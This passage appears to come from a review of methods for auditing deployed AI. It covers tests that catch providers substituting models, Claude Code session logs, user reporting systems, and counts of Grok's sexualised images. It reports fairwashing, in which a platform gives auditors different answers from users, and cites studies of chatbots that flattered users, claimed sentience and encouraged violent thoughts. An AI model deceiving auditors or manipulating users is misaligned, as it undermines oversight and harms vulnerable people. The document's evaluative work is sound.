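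Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, build the composite null into the test. They observe that a changed setting tends to shift all of a model's answers together, while a provider that substitutes another model for some requests adds individual answers that the claimed model would be unlikely to write. The auditor runs the claimed model locally and calculates each returned answer's surprisal, a measure of how unlikely the model was to write it. The auditor then finds the single temperature that best centres the scores for the whole batch, which removes most of the general shift, and counts the answers whose surprisal is still more than three standard deviations too high. To set the threshold, the auditor repeats the procedure on local answers under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and uses the most lenient result.

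The test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% across 26 endpoints that served the advertised model. When a substitute model answered a tenth of 200 requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It did much worse when the developer's own platform served the previous release in place of the claimed model. On longer answers, it detected this substitution at most 7% of the time, even when a quarter of the answers came from the older model.

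Audit results also depend heavily on the list of legitimate configurations. When Mei and colleagues left repetition and presence penalties off the list, the false-alarm rate for the developer's own endpoint rose to 26.9% in one set of tests. An endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones.

In CertClaim, the method of Lu and colleagues, the claim includes a list of configurations that the provider may use. The auditor draws up this list from public documents and runs coding tasks with the claimed model in each configuration. The auditor then compares the suspect service with each configuration on several kinds of evidence, including the agent's workflow, its usage and its answers to separate test questions. The auditor can reject the claim only after ruling out every configuration. A single configuration has to explain all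 the evidence, so a substitute model can't pass by resembling one configuration in its workflow and another in its test answers.

Lu and colleagues tried CertClaim in 18 settings and found no clear evidence of a false-alarm rate above 5% in any of them. On average, a randomly chosen audit of a substitute looked more suspicious than a randomly chosen audit of an honest service 99.2% of the time. CertClaim was worse at detecting models made by blending the claimed model's weights with those of a close relative. *AgentProv* (2026) identifies models by which tools they choose and reports rejecting all 630 mismatched pairs in its own experiments, but Lu and colleagues found that its false-alarm rate was too high in all 18 of their settings.

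CertClaim's low false-alarm rate depends on an accurate list of legitimate configurations. An auditor who omits one may accuse an honest provider, but a provider that can add configurations freely may use them to hide a cheaper service. The provider should therefore commit to the list before the audit.

### Testing the developer instead of a reseller

Auditors have mostly used these tests to catch resellers, so they could use the developer's official service as a trusted reference. If the developer changes its official model, any new reference answers will come from the changed model, and a reseller that passes requests on faithfully will still match them.

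| Test | Source of the reference answers | Can it test the developer's own endpoint? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gao and colleagues | Public weights, or the same API at an earlier date | Yes |
| Fang and colleagues | A trusted endpoint at a fixed host | Only against answers saved earlier |
| Miao and colleagues | The official API, or a self-hosted copy of an open model | Against saved answers or public weights |
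| Mei and colleagues | Public weights | Yes, but only for open models |
| Lu and colleagues | Public weights, or the official endpoint for closed models | Yes for open models; against saved answers for closed ones |

Even the choice of a trusted endpoint can be doubtful. Fang and colleagues took their reference answers for Claude Opus 4.6 from Amazon's Bedrock service, reached through the intermediary OpenRouter. Bedrock's Llama endpoints were among those Gao and colleagues had flagged most often in 2024. An auditor should therefore record exactly where the reference came from, though the Llama results don't suggest that anything was wrong with Bedrock's Claude service.

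For a closed model, the auditor can save answers on the day of the original evaluation and use them as the reference, sending the same prompts with the same settings later and comparing the results. This can help when users suspect that a service has got worse, as users of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code did. The comparison can't show that the service was unaltered on the day the answers were saved, and a difference may come from the software around the model instead of the weights. Frequent checks need a stricter threshold. An auditor who tests an unchanged service every week at the usual 5% significance level has about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, and would need a level of about 0.1% for each test to reduce that chance to 5%.

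An earlier snapshot from the evaluator's own account won't reveal special treatment if the developer treated that account differently from the start. To detect this, the evaluator needs answers that ordinary customers obtained without the developer knowing they were part of an evaluation. The customers and the evaluator should use the same interface, model name and settings at about the same time. Comparing several customers' answers with one another also helps. If two ordinary accounts differ as much as the evaluator's account differs from either, the developer may be trying out different versions on everyone.

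### When a system answers auditors differently

Researchers who study fairness audits have formalized this problem, which they call audit manipulation or fairwashing. A platform gives auditors answers that pass the test while giving its users different ones. In most of this work, the system makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and the auditor checks whether it treats two groups equally.

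*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023, first released as *On the relevance of APIs facing fairwashed audits*) proves that an auditor with only one source can't detect a manipulation large enough to pass the audit. The platform knows the questions and the fairness measure, so it can change just enough answers to meet the standard. An honest and fair system could have given the same answers, and asking more questions through the same channel doesn't help because the auditor still has nothing else to compare the answers with.

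One proposal is for the auditor to compare the official audit interface with a second source that the platform doesn't control or can't easily tailor to the auditor, such as the interface that ordinary users see. The two sources may not record the same details, so even an honest platform will produce some apparent mismatches. If the auditor knows how often the matching method makes mistakes, a mismatch count far above that level is evidence of manipulation. The auditor must estimate this error rate from outside data, because a platform that supplies the estimate can inflate it to hide its own changes.

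To test the idea, the researchers simulated a system that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. It gave women a positive result at 24% of the rate for men, far below a standard of 80%. The simulated platform then changed some of the negative results for women to positive, but only on the audit interface. Changing 32% of them was enough to make the system appear fair. The auditor's second source showed names but not gender, so the auditor guessed gender from first names and was right 94.2% of the time. When the auditor used 127 of its 750 queries to compare the sources, it detected the manipulation 70% of the time.

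Some evidence from real platforms suggests that the comparison is worth making. The same paper cites researchers who found discrepancies between TikTok's official API and its public interface during the 2024 European elections. A technical fault could cause a discrepancy, so it doesn't prove that a platform meant to deceive, but the API's output alone had raised no suspicion. The method's weak point is its assumption that the platform doesn't recognise auditors when they use the public interface. The researchers suggest disguising the auditor's network address and imitating normal behaviour.

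An auditor with no second source may still know what correct answers look like. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) describes this knowledge as a set of models the auditor would consider plausible. A platform that knows this set can always choose answers that are both plausible and fair, so a public dataset gives no protection. A private set of correctly labelled examples can help, because a platform that changes its answers to look fair will often make them less accurate. The auditor suspects manipulation if the platform makes more errors than a competent system should.

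In experiments with census records and photographs of celebrities, platforms could hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points between two groups. Giving the auditor up to 5,000 examples eliminated the hidden gap in only one of four cases, the easy task of recognising whether someone was smiling. Honest systems make more mistakes on harder tasks, so the auditor has to tolerate more errors, and the platform can cheat more without being caught. These results describe a worst case in which the platform receives all the audit questions at once and knows that they come from an auditor. An evaluator who gets access from the developer may be close to this worst case, since the developer knows which account the questions come from.

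Neither paper documents a developer secretly giving evaluators a different language model (Meta's tuned Llama 4 was openly labelled experimental). The methods don't all work equally well on chatbots. Evaluators can use private questions with known answers to catch a provider that distorts its answers to pass a test, because the distortion causes errors. But if the developer gives evaluators a better model than customers get, they will see fewer errors, and can detect the difference only by comparing their answers with those customers get.

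## What can users' own records and reports show?

Some users already have the evidence an evaluator needs, because their software saved it before anyone planned a test. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps a log of each session on the user's computer. In spring 2026, one large set of these logs became the main evidence that the tool had got worse. Anthropic later published an account of what had gone wrong, which outsiders can compare with the logs.

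### What the Claude Code logs recorded

On 2 April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, filed a public complaint that February's updates had made Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks" (date and wording from VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*). She wrote that "we" had mined months of logs (quoted in PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*). But the logs seem to belong to one engineer, benvanik, who posted the analysis separately as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026) and called the data his own.

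The analysis covered 6,852 sessions between 30 January and 1 April. They contained 234,760 tool calls, which are actions such as opening, searching or editing a file, and 17,871 thinking blocks, which are stretches of the model's reasoning. The main measures were:

- Reads per edit, the number of times the agent read a file for each edit it made. This fell from 6.6 in the two weeks to 12 February to 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. It is a rough guide to how much the agent checked before acting.
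- Edits to files the agent had not recently read, which rose from 6.2% to 33.7% of all edits. This is closer to a measure of error, since an agent can easily break code it hasn't looked at.
- Interruptions by the user, which rose from 0.9 to 5.9 per thousand tool calls. These depend on the user's patience as well as the agent's work.
- Length of reasoning, which fell from an estimated 2,200 characters per block in early February to about 600 after 12 March.

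None of these measures whether the finished code worked. The last is also indirect, because only 7,146 of the thinking blocks contained readable text. The others held only a "signature", a long string. McCanna explains in *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic* that this string contains Claude's reasoning, encrypted with a key that Anthropic keeps. In blocks that had both, longer signatures went with longer text (a correlation of 0.97), so benvanik's analysis used signature length to estimate the length of the reasoning in the others.

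Claude analysed the logs and wrote the report. That matters little for the counts, which anyone with the logs could repeat using a short program, but it is a reason to check the interpretation. For example, the report treats it as striking that a script for catching phrases such as "good stopping point" fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. But according to the same report, benvanik built the script in response to the bad behaviour, so it may not have been running earlier.

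The good period, which serves as the baseline, also has much less data. The report's percentages imply about 1,160 edits in that period and about 14,900 in the bad one. Claude had deleted most of benvanik's January logs, and February's may be incomplete too. They contain 5,608 user prompts but only 1,498 requests to the model, and a prompt normally needs at least one request.

The work had also changed. In February benvanik ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of one project, and in early March he moved to five to ten or more at a time across ten projects. New projects and less supervision could change how often an agent reads files or needs correcting, even if the agent stays the same. The report acknowledges the expansion when it discusses costs, but doesn't adjust the quality measures for it.

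### How well Anthropic's explanation fits

Anthropic published its postmortem, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, on 23 April. It attributed the complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March it lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, to shorten long waits. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March it introduced a bug in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to clear old reasoning once, but went on clearing it at every turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
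- On 16 April it told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. One test later showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

Setting these dates beside the weekly log figures shows how much of the decline they could explain.

| Week beginning | Reads per edit | Known change that week |
| --- | --- | --- |
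| 26 January (logs start on the 30th) | 21.8 | |
| 2 February | 6.3 | |
| 9 February | 5.2 | Model starts deciding how long to reason (not in the postmortem) |
| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 23 February | 3.2 | |
| 2 March | 2.5 | Default effort lowered |
| 9 March | 2.2 | |
| 16 March | 1.7 | |
| 23 March | 2.0 | Bug starts clearing reasoning |
| 30 March (logs end on 1 April) | 1.6 | |

The postmortem confirms that Claude Code got worse for many users in March and that reduced or lost reasoning was part of the cause. It also offers an explanation for separate complaints that usage limits ran out too fast, since the bug made requests take more computation to process. But the logs cover only the first week of the bug and end before the third change.

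The log analysis linked the decline to the gradual disappearance of readable reasoning between 5 and 12 March. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, replied that Anthropic had only stopped displaying the reasoning and that the model was still doing it. The logs are consistent with this, since the estimated length of the reasoning had already fallen to about 560 characters in the first days of March and was about 600 once all of it was hidden. Hiding the text still made the decline harder for users to investigate, and it shows that a developer can influence what users' own records contain.

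Anthropic's postmortem does not explain the February decline. Reads per edit had more than halved, and estimated reasoning had fallen by two-thirds, before the first of the three changes it lists as causes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) says the symptoms in the logs "align closely" with these causes, which is fair for March but not for February.

In his reply, Cherny had suggested that the February change was caused by "adaptive thinking", in which the model decides how long to reason. Claude Code had switched to it on 9 February, when the model Opus 4.6 launched. After reading five transcripts that another user submitted, Cherny found that the model had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, although effort was set to high. He suggested turning adaptive thinking off. One commenter said this helped a great deal, but the user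 who had sent the transcripts still got poor results.

Adaptive thinking is a plausible explanation for the February drop because the timing fits. The new model also fits the timing and may read fewer files, but the analysis doesn't separate results by model. The report's author said on Hacker News that he had seen shallow reasoning for a month with adaptive thinking off and effort at its maximum. If so, changes to the default settings can't explain his results in March. The change in his workload might explain some of the fall in reads per edit, but the logs alone can't show how much.

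### Why a test of the API would have missed it

Anthropic said that its API was unaffected, because all three faults were in the software around the model. An evaluator who had compared API answers from February and April, using fixed settings, would probably have concluded correctly that the model hadn't changed, but missed the faults in the product. The logs recorded the product as someone used it, including long sessions, idle periods and the default settings that week.

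This is also partly why Anthropic was slow to find the faults. Many of its staff used a different build from the public one, an unrelated internal experiment made the bug harder to reproduce, and its standard tests missed the effect of the word limits. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company initially implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. In the postmortem, Anthropic said that users who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples had made the fixes possible.

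Users had also complained about Claude's answers the year before, in August and early September 2025, and Anthropic traced the problem to three bugs in the infrastructure that runs its models. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system picked worse outputs too often. These bugs affected how the model itself was served, so repeated API tests would have been more likely to detect them. In a statement quoted by Willison, Anthropic said it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. In both years, users were right that something had changed but much less reliable about why.

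### Many complaints do not make a rate

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reported that the routing fault affected 16% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. No outsider could have calculated that figure, because only Anthropic knew the total number of requests. Developers may also track dissatisfaction directly. Scientific American reported that Claude Code searches users' messages for signs of frustration, which lets Anthropic see whether the rate rises from one release to the next. Users can count their own frustrated messages, as benvanik did, but can't tell whether other people's increased.

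Laurenzo's complaint soon had more than 2,200 reactions and 293 comments. These show that many people recognised the problem, but not that thousands had observed it independently. After reading that "simplest fix" is a sign of shallow reasoning, people will notice the phrase more often, and some will blame mistakes they would once have ignored on a decline in the model. Complaints and logs from before the publicity are better evidence, but many users no longer have the logs because Claude Code deletes them after a few weeks by default.

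The users with the most data are often unusual. The workflows in benvanik's report involved more than 50 agent sessions at once and unsupervised runs of over 30 minutes. Such a user may discover a fault that others would rarely meet, but his figures can't be applied to someone who occasionally asks Claude Code for a small change.

### Turning reports into something testable

Social media can spread complaints quickly, but it favours the ones that are funny or alarming. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o about a week after users began posting examples of its extreme flattery. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, suggest that likes and reposts were a crude way of adding up reports. Reddit threads from about the same time described severe delusions after long use of ChatGPT, but these drew no comparably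 decisive response. That problem was harder to fix, but the researchers think it may also have mattered that the stories circulated as individual narratives.

Aggregated individual reporting, a proposal first released in June 2025, would be a permanent system for people affected by a particular AI product to report specific experiences. An administrator combines the reports over time, and a pattern that meets a set condition leads to action. The administrator can be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body. A report might contain a transcript, the date, a description of the harm and some information about the person. It can cover one answer or several weeks of conversation.

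The administrator can group reports by who was affected or by the text of the complaint, using software to match similar descriptions. In one of the researchers' examples, clinicians comment on mistakes by an AI tool that writes up medical appointments. Their comments might show that the tool often gets medicines wrong when patients must take them on a schedule. An evaluator could test this by giving the tool matched recordings with and without such schedules.

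Checking for a statistical pattern after every new report creates many chances of a false alarm, which sequential tests account for. Suppose 20% of an app's users have a new version. If the version makes no difference, about 20% of complaints should come from them, but the administrator suspects the share is 40%. The test starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 2 (40 divided by 20) for each complaint from the new version and by 0.75 (60 divided by 80) for each complaint from the old one. If the version makes no difference and the complaints are independent, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the administrator checks. If 7 of the first 12 complaints come from the new version, the score is about 30, which justifies an investigation.

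This depends on knowing that 20% of users have the new version, which the developer may not disclose. People with the new version may also complain more because they have read that it is bad. If the administrator allows for this by treating any share up to 30% as normal, the same 12 complaints give a score of only about 3.5. Organised campaigns are harder to allow for. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that people could flood a system with hostile reports, as they do with online reviews.

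The best precedent is the US system for reporting side effects of vaccines. Doctors noticed cases of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, and later analysis of the reports indicated that the added risk was concentrated in younger men. Dai and colleagues knew of no comparable public system in mainstream use for AI.

### Getting a usable report to the right people

Patterns are easier to find when reports contain the same details. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that their forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model, its version and how the user reached it, but most forms asked only for the model's name. In the Claude Code case, grouping reports by name alone would have mixed together users with different effort settings, software versions and idle times.

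FLARE-AI is an open-source form for reporting AI flaws that Longpre and colleagues presented in June 2026. The person reporting a flaw first states whether it has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form directs the person to the appropriate authorities, because even holding the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise, the first two answers determine which questions follow, and the person fills in between six required fields and a maximum of 30. The form then produces a report that other software can read, and can send it to several developers, security agencies and incident databases at once.

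Sending a report to several recipients is useful when a flaw affects several companies' models, since a report sent to only one company may never reach the others. But FLARE-AI doesn't store reports by default, so a recipient still has to collect and group them. Anyone who combines several recipients' records will also need to remove duplicates, or one person's report could look like several independent reports. Longpre and colleagues tried early versions of the form with security researchers, but haven't yet tested whether it increases reporting or speeds up repairs.

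### From remembered harm to donated conversations

Research on delusions linked to chatbots shows what users' reports can establish and where chat transcripts are needed. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed reports collected by the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots. Removing duplicates and unusable answers left 185 of 237 responses, about half from the people affected and half from relatives, partners and others. Clinicians judged that 102 of these accounts described delusions, and that the chatbot had endorsed the person's beliefs in 50 of those. The clinicians agreed only moderately on which accounts described delusions, since many were short and written from memory.

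Everyone in the sample had chosen to report harm, so the sample can't show how common such harm is or whether chatbots caused it. Most of the 86 accounts with a date placed the start of the harm between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues point out that GPT-4o became excessively flattering in April 2025, and that ChatGPT gained memory across conversations that month. Growing use of chatbots could also explain the pattern. So could the survey's timing, because it opened in August 2025 and people may be more likely to report recent events. Someone with access to the old model could distinguish between some of these explanations by running the same long conversations with the April update and the version before it, and with memory on and off.

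Transcripts show what the chatbot wrote. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm. Some users uploaded their logs through a survey, and others provided them through the Human Line Project. The researchers defined 28 kinds of message and had a Gemini model label the logs. On a sample of 560 messages, the model agreed with the researchers nearly as well as they agreed with one another.

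In the donated conversations, more than 80% of the chatbots' messages contained signs of flattery or excessive agreement, and in 21.2% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. The researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions, so these rates don't measure how chatbots behave with ordinary users. Conversations ran longer after messages of romantic interest or claims of sentience, but the logs can't show whether such messages prolonged the conversations or were more likely when the user and chatbot were already deeply engaged.

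Logs like these can contain medical details, sexual conversations and information about people who never agreed to take part, while coding logs can contain an employer's confidential code. The Human Line Project removed identifying details from the survey answers and its share of the chat logs before giving them to researchers. Morrin and colleagues kept the written accounts private, which protects the people who wrote them but prevents most outsiders from checking how the clinicians classified the accounts. Privacy law may restrict sharing further.

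A repeatable test can avoid some of this difficulty, because other evaluators can run it without collecting new private conversations. Moore, Mock and colleagues developed one such test, *DelusionEval* (2026), to measure chatbot behaviours linked to delusions. They argue that these tests need long, realistic conversations like those vulnerable people have, which existing collections of general chat logs don't provide.

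## How well do public outputs and incident databases measure harm?

Conversations with a chatbot are usually private, so outsiders can seldom randomly sample a product's outputs. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is a partial exception because it has a public account on the social network X. In late December 2025, large numbers of X users began asking that account to alter photographs of other people, and Grok posted the results publicly. Many of the images were sexualised, and some showed children. Several outside organisations then counted them.

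### From 20,000 images to 3 million

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted in the 11 days from 29 December. It classified 12,995 of them as sexualised, including 101 that appeared to show children. Scaling those counts up to all the posted images gives about 3.0 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. CCDH's own estimates, 3,002,712 and 23,338, are in a table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

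A sample of this size can't support such exact figures. If a share p of n sampled images belongs to some class, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For all sexualised images, p is 0.65 and the margin is about 0.66 percentage points, or about 31,000 images, which is 1% of the estimate. For images of children, p is only 0.005 and the margin is about 0.1 points, or 4,500 images. That is 19% of the estimate, so sampling error alone leaves a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. For a rare class, the relative error depends mainly on the number of cases in the sample, which here was only 101.

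### Classifier errors matter more for rare images

The sampling margin doesn't account for misclassified images. CCDH used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini model to judge whether each image was photorealistic and sexualised and how old the person looked, according to Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026). Such a model can miss real cases and wrongly flag other images.

If the model catches 95% of the images of children and wrongly flags 0.3% of all the others, it would wrongly flag about 60 images in a sample of 20,000. If it flagged 101 in all, about 41 would be correct, and adding the few it missed would bring the true number to about 43. Scaled up from the sample, that is about 10,000 images instead of 23,000. In general, the true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate), where the sensitivity here is 95% and the false-positive rate is 0.3%.

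The same error rates would hardly change the larger estimate. About 20 of the 13,000 flagged images would be false alarms, and allowing for missed cases would raise the total from 3.0 million to about 3.2 million.

These error rates are illustrative. Red Hot Cyber reports that the model had an F1 score of 95%. F1 combines the share of flagged images that are correct with the share of real cases found. But a model could do badly on the rare class without lowering an overall average much, so a single score doesn't show how well this one did on that class.

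CCDH therefore needed people to check the images of children, and Red Hot Cyber reports that they checked every one to confirm that the subjects were clearly minors. This check removes the main reason to cut the estimate to 10,000, but it doesn't recover images the model missed, so the estimate may be slightly too low. The South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* quotes a CCDH spokesperson as saying that the estimates came from a "manually reviewed, representative sample", which could suggest that people checked all 20,000 images. But more detailed accounts describe AI classification followed by manual review of some images, so the 3 million figure probably depends mostly on the model.

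An earlier sample is another reason for caution about the smaller number. Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January for *Grok Unleashed*, a study for the European nonprofit AI Forensics. A Gemini model classified 2% of them, about 400, as showing someone who looked 18 or younger. Bouchaud examined these by hand and found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal clothing. That is 0.15% of the sample, less than a third of CCDH's 0.5%.

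Chance can't explain a gap that large. The two samples overlap by only a few days, CCDH's definition covered more than clothing, and the reviewers may have judged age differently. The uncertainty about the number of children is therefore wider than the 19% margin. Bouchaud also checked 100 images to confirm the overall results. That is enough to confirm, to within ten percentage points, that about half showed people in minimal clothing, but a random 100 would probably include none of the 30.

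### Why The New York Times counted 1.8 million

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported a lower total of 1.8 million for The New York Times. The newspaper used one AI model to detect women and another to detect sexual content in 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January, and staff checked a selection by hand. It cautiously estimated that at least 41% were sexualised images of women. The total is 41% of the 4.4 million images Grok posted between 31 December and 8 January.

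The Times's estimate is lower than CCDH's 3 million mainly because the Times counted only women and CCDH counted everyone. The Times's shorter period explains little of the 1.2 million difference, since CCDH's two extra days added only about 0.2 million images of any kind. According to The Independent's account of CCDH's results, reposted by Newswav, almost 2 million of the sexualised images showed women, which is close to the Times's figure. Two organisations with different models and samples therefore roughly agree on the scale.

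Neither count measures how many people Grok sexualised against their will. CCDH counted any photorealistic image of a person in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, as well as more explicit images. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that CCDH didn't look at the prompts, so it couldn't separate altered photographs of real people from pictures Grok made from text descriptions. Some people may have asked for images of themselves. In Bouchaud's data, 97.5% of the people who mentioned Grok in a reply were replying to somebody else's post, which suggests that these requests were a minority, but the mentions included ordinary questions as well as requests for images.

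### Testing the fix

Around 9 January, X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users. On 14 January it announced that it would no longer let anyone use the account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. In an early test, AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of Grok's images on X that showed people in minimal clothing fell from about half at the end of December to below 10% by 13–14 January.

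X had clearly changed something, but the comparison can't separate the effects of the two restrictions. The people making requests had also changed. Verified users generated 22% of the images before the paywall and virtually all afterwards, and some users may have stopped asking because of the publicity. Conger and colleagues found more direct evidence of a block, since Grok now largely ignored requests for bikinis, though it still produced some other revealing outfits.

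The restrictions did not apply to Grok's separate app and website. AI Forensics found that people could still make sexualised images of individuals with Grok on 20 January, and that the app and website produced far more explicit material than the account on X. Most of the 2,000 user conversations with Grok that it analysed contained nudity or sexual activity, but this sample may not be representative, because most conversations on the app are private. X's statement about its own account was therefore partly true in mid-January, but it did not hold for Grok in general. Months later, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that such images were still on Grok's website and disappeared after inquiries to the companies.

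A larger study, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), examined the account's activity on X after the fix. The researchers collected 2 million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March, after X had declined to give them data. They looked for conversations in which a user explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok complied. An AI model flagged 2,643 of the 50,041 image conversations it could examine, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of those flagged. The human review lowered the measured rate from 5.3% to 3.05%.

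They came closer to measuring consent than the earlier counts did, but still had to infer it from the wording. In 57 of the confirmed cases, users presented themselves as the person in the picture. Leaving these out lowers the rate to 2.94%. The range from 2.94% to 3.05% therefore reflects only this choice, and two other problems could matter more:

- The researchers couldn't retrieve the images from another 1,436 conversations, perhaps because users or X had deleted them. Depending on how many of these were abusive, the rate across all the conversations could be anywhere from 3.0% to 5.8%.
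- The reviewer checked only the conversations that the model had flagged. In a validation sample, the model appears to have missed about one case among 100 conversations it had cleared. If it missed 1% of the 47,400 it cleared in the full study, there were about 470 more cases and the rate was about 4%. A single missed case is too little evidence for a firm correction, but it shows how a small error among the many cleared conversations can matter.

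Despite these uncertainties, the 1,526 confirmed cases show that X's block was incomplete. The study has no comparable data from before the fix, so it can't show whether abuse had fallen since January. Comparing the counts side by side shows why they aren't evidence of a steady decline.

| Count | Images from | What it measures | Share of Grok's images on X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | People in minimal clothing | 53% |
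| CCDH | 29 December–8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| AI Forensics | 13–14 January | People in minimal clothing | Under 10% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February–27 March | Requests to sexualise a real person that Grok carried out | About 3% (of image conversations) |

### How incident databases collect their cases

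Most AI products don't publish their outputs as Grok does, so outsiders often turn to incident databases, which collect reports of individual failures. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the best known, which work quite differently.

The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers to submit reports, mostly news articles, and on editors to group reports of the same event. It defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. By spring 2026 it held 1,460 incidents. 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, so its coverage depends partly on what a small number of people read.

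The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an automated monitor. It receives clusters of news articles about the same event, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated news. It had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards at about the same time. It didn't necessarily find six times as many separate events, because it processes articles in a rolling four-day window, and an article that appears a week later can create another entry for the same event. It also records articles about general trends as if they were single incidents.

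Counting database entries can overstate the number of incidents. Most people would see Grok's generation of sexualized images in January 2026 as one continuing episode, but it has at least four entries. The OECD listed *Grok AI Generates Sexualized Images of Minors* (2026) on 2 January, *Grok AI Generates Harmful Sexualized Deepfake Images, Triggers International Investigations* (2026) on 5 January, and *Grok AI Under Global Scrutiny for Generating Sexualized and Abusive Deepfake Content* (2026) on 21 January. A fourth entry followed on 23 January.

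Before a harm appears in either database, someone has to notice it, recognise that AI was involved, record it and tell somebody who publishes it, and then the report has to be found and accepted. If half of the remaining cases passed each of these six steps, fewer than 2% would end up in the database. In practice, sudden, dramatic events with English-speaking victims are more likely to pass these steps. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which analyses 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce a single event for anyone to report.

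### How "sexualised" became "non-consensual"

The fourth OECD entry, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), states that Grok produced "around 3 million non-consensual sexualized images". The number comes from CCDH, which counted sexualised images but had no information about consent. The entry has a label showing that an AI system wrote the summary and a notice warning readers not to treat it as the OECD's official view. A researcher who downloads thousands of entries could easily miss the label and the notice.

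Human journalists made similar changes. Heise's *Analyses* described the images in both the CCDH and New York Times counts as "sexualized deepfakes", which implies images of real people. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) made the same change in its headline, but its summary kept CCDH's wording. Red Hot Cyber called the images "sexually explicit", a term that doesn't apply to many pictures of people in swimwear.

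An evaluator should therefore find the original count and its definition before using a figure from a database. The OECD entry repeats CCDH's estimate, so it adds no independent support for it.

The AI Incident Database's human editors can preserve more of the original uncertainty. Its *Incident 1511* concerns users who asked Grok to undo redactions in photographs released by the US government. The editors wrote that Grok "allegedly" generated images in response to 27 of 31 requests, named the investigative group Bellingcat as the source, and explained how they chose the incident's date.

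### More reports do not mean more danger

A rising number of incidents can mean that AI systems have become more harmful, that more people are using them, or that journalists are paying more attention. Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these causes for one serious harm, conversations in which a chatbot encourages suicide or self-harm, or fails to discourage it.

The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The researchers estimated that the number of harmful conversations behind those entries rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all the increase came from two 2025 entries that described whole populations of users or chatbots instead of single events. In the OECD monitor, matching entries rose from 8 to 77. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, only one individual case remained for 2024 and three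 for 2025.

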